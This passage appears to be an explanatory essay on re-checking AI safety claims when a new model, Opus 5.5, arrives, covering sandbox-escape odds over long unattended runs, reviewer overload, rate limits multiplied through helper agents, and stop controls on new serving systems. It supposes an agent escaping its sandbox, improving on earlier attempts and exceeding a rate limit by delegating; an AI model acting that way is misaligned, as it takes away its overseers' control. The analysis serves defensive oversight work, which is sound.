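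A safety claim can weaken when a new model runs for longer, even if the model is no more skilled. One early tester left Opus 5.5 working unattended across six code repositories for more than 18 hours. If the chance of escape from the sandbox that survived 3,000 one-hour attempts stays below one in 1,000 per hour, an 18-hour run could have a chance of up to 1.8%. The chance could be higher, because an agent that remembers its earlier attempts can improve on them. To support a figure of one in 1,000 for each 18-hour run, the developer would need about 3,000 attempts of that length, which would take 11 days with 200 sandboxes running in parallel.

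Long runs also affect human reviewers. An approval request at three in the morning either stops the work or goes to a tired reviewer, so the company will be tempted to let more actions run without approval. Anthropic reports that another tester used Opus 5.5 to convert 680,000 lines of code in less than a day. A reviewer who read 500 lines an hour would need 34 working weeks to check the result. The claim that a person has reviewed every change would then be either false or meaningless. The company would need a different claim, for example that automated tests cover the converted code and that a person has read the parts that handle money or passwords.

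Configuration claims must be checked again when a new model gets new tools or wider permissions, because each can create a route that the old evidence did not cover. Testers found Opus 5.5 better at delegating work to other agents. If every helper receives its own limit of 200 commands an hour, an agent and its ten helpers can together issue 2,200. The rate limiter would still pass its old tests because it stops each agent at 200, so someone has to notice that the claim was about the total.

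A safeguard can disappear when the serving system, meaning the software and machines that run the model, changes. Customers can get Opus 5.5, for example, from Anthropic or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. A company that switches supplier along with the model has to check again where its data goes, who can read the logs and whether the stop button works. A developer that adopts a new inference engine has to trigger a stop on it and time how long the stop takes, to check that a control like OpenAI's Control Room still works.

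Companies can make these checks easier by staggering the changes. If a company moves the old model into the new sandbox first, it can check the configuration using a model whose normal behaviour it already knows. It can then replace the model, and grant longer runs and wider permissions only after the new model has worked for a while under the old limits. If something goes wrong, the latest change is the likely cause. The company should also store the old permissions with the old model so that a rollback restores both. Otherwise, the old model would run with tools and access that nobody had tested it with.
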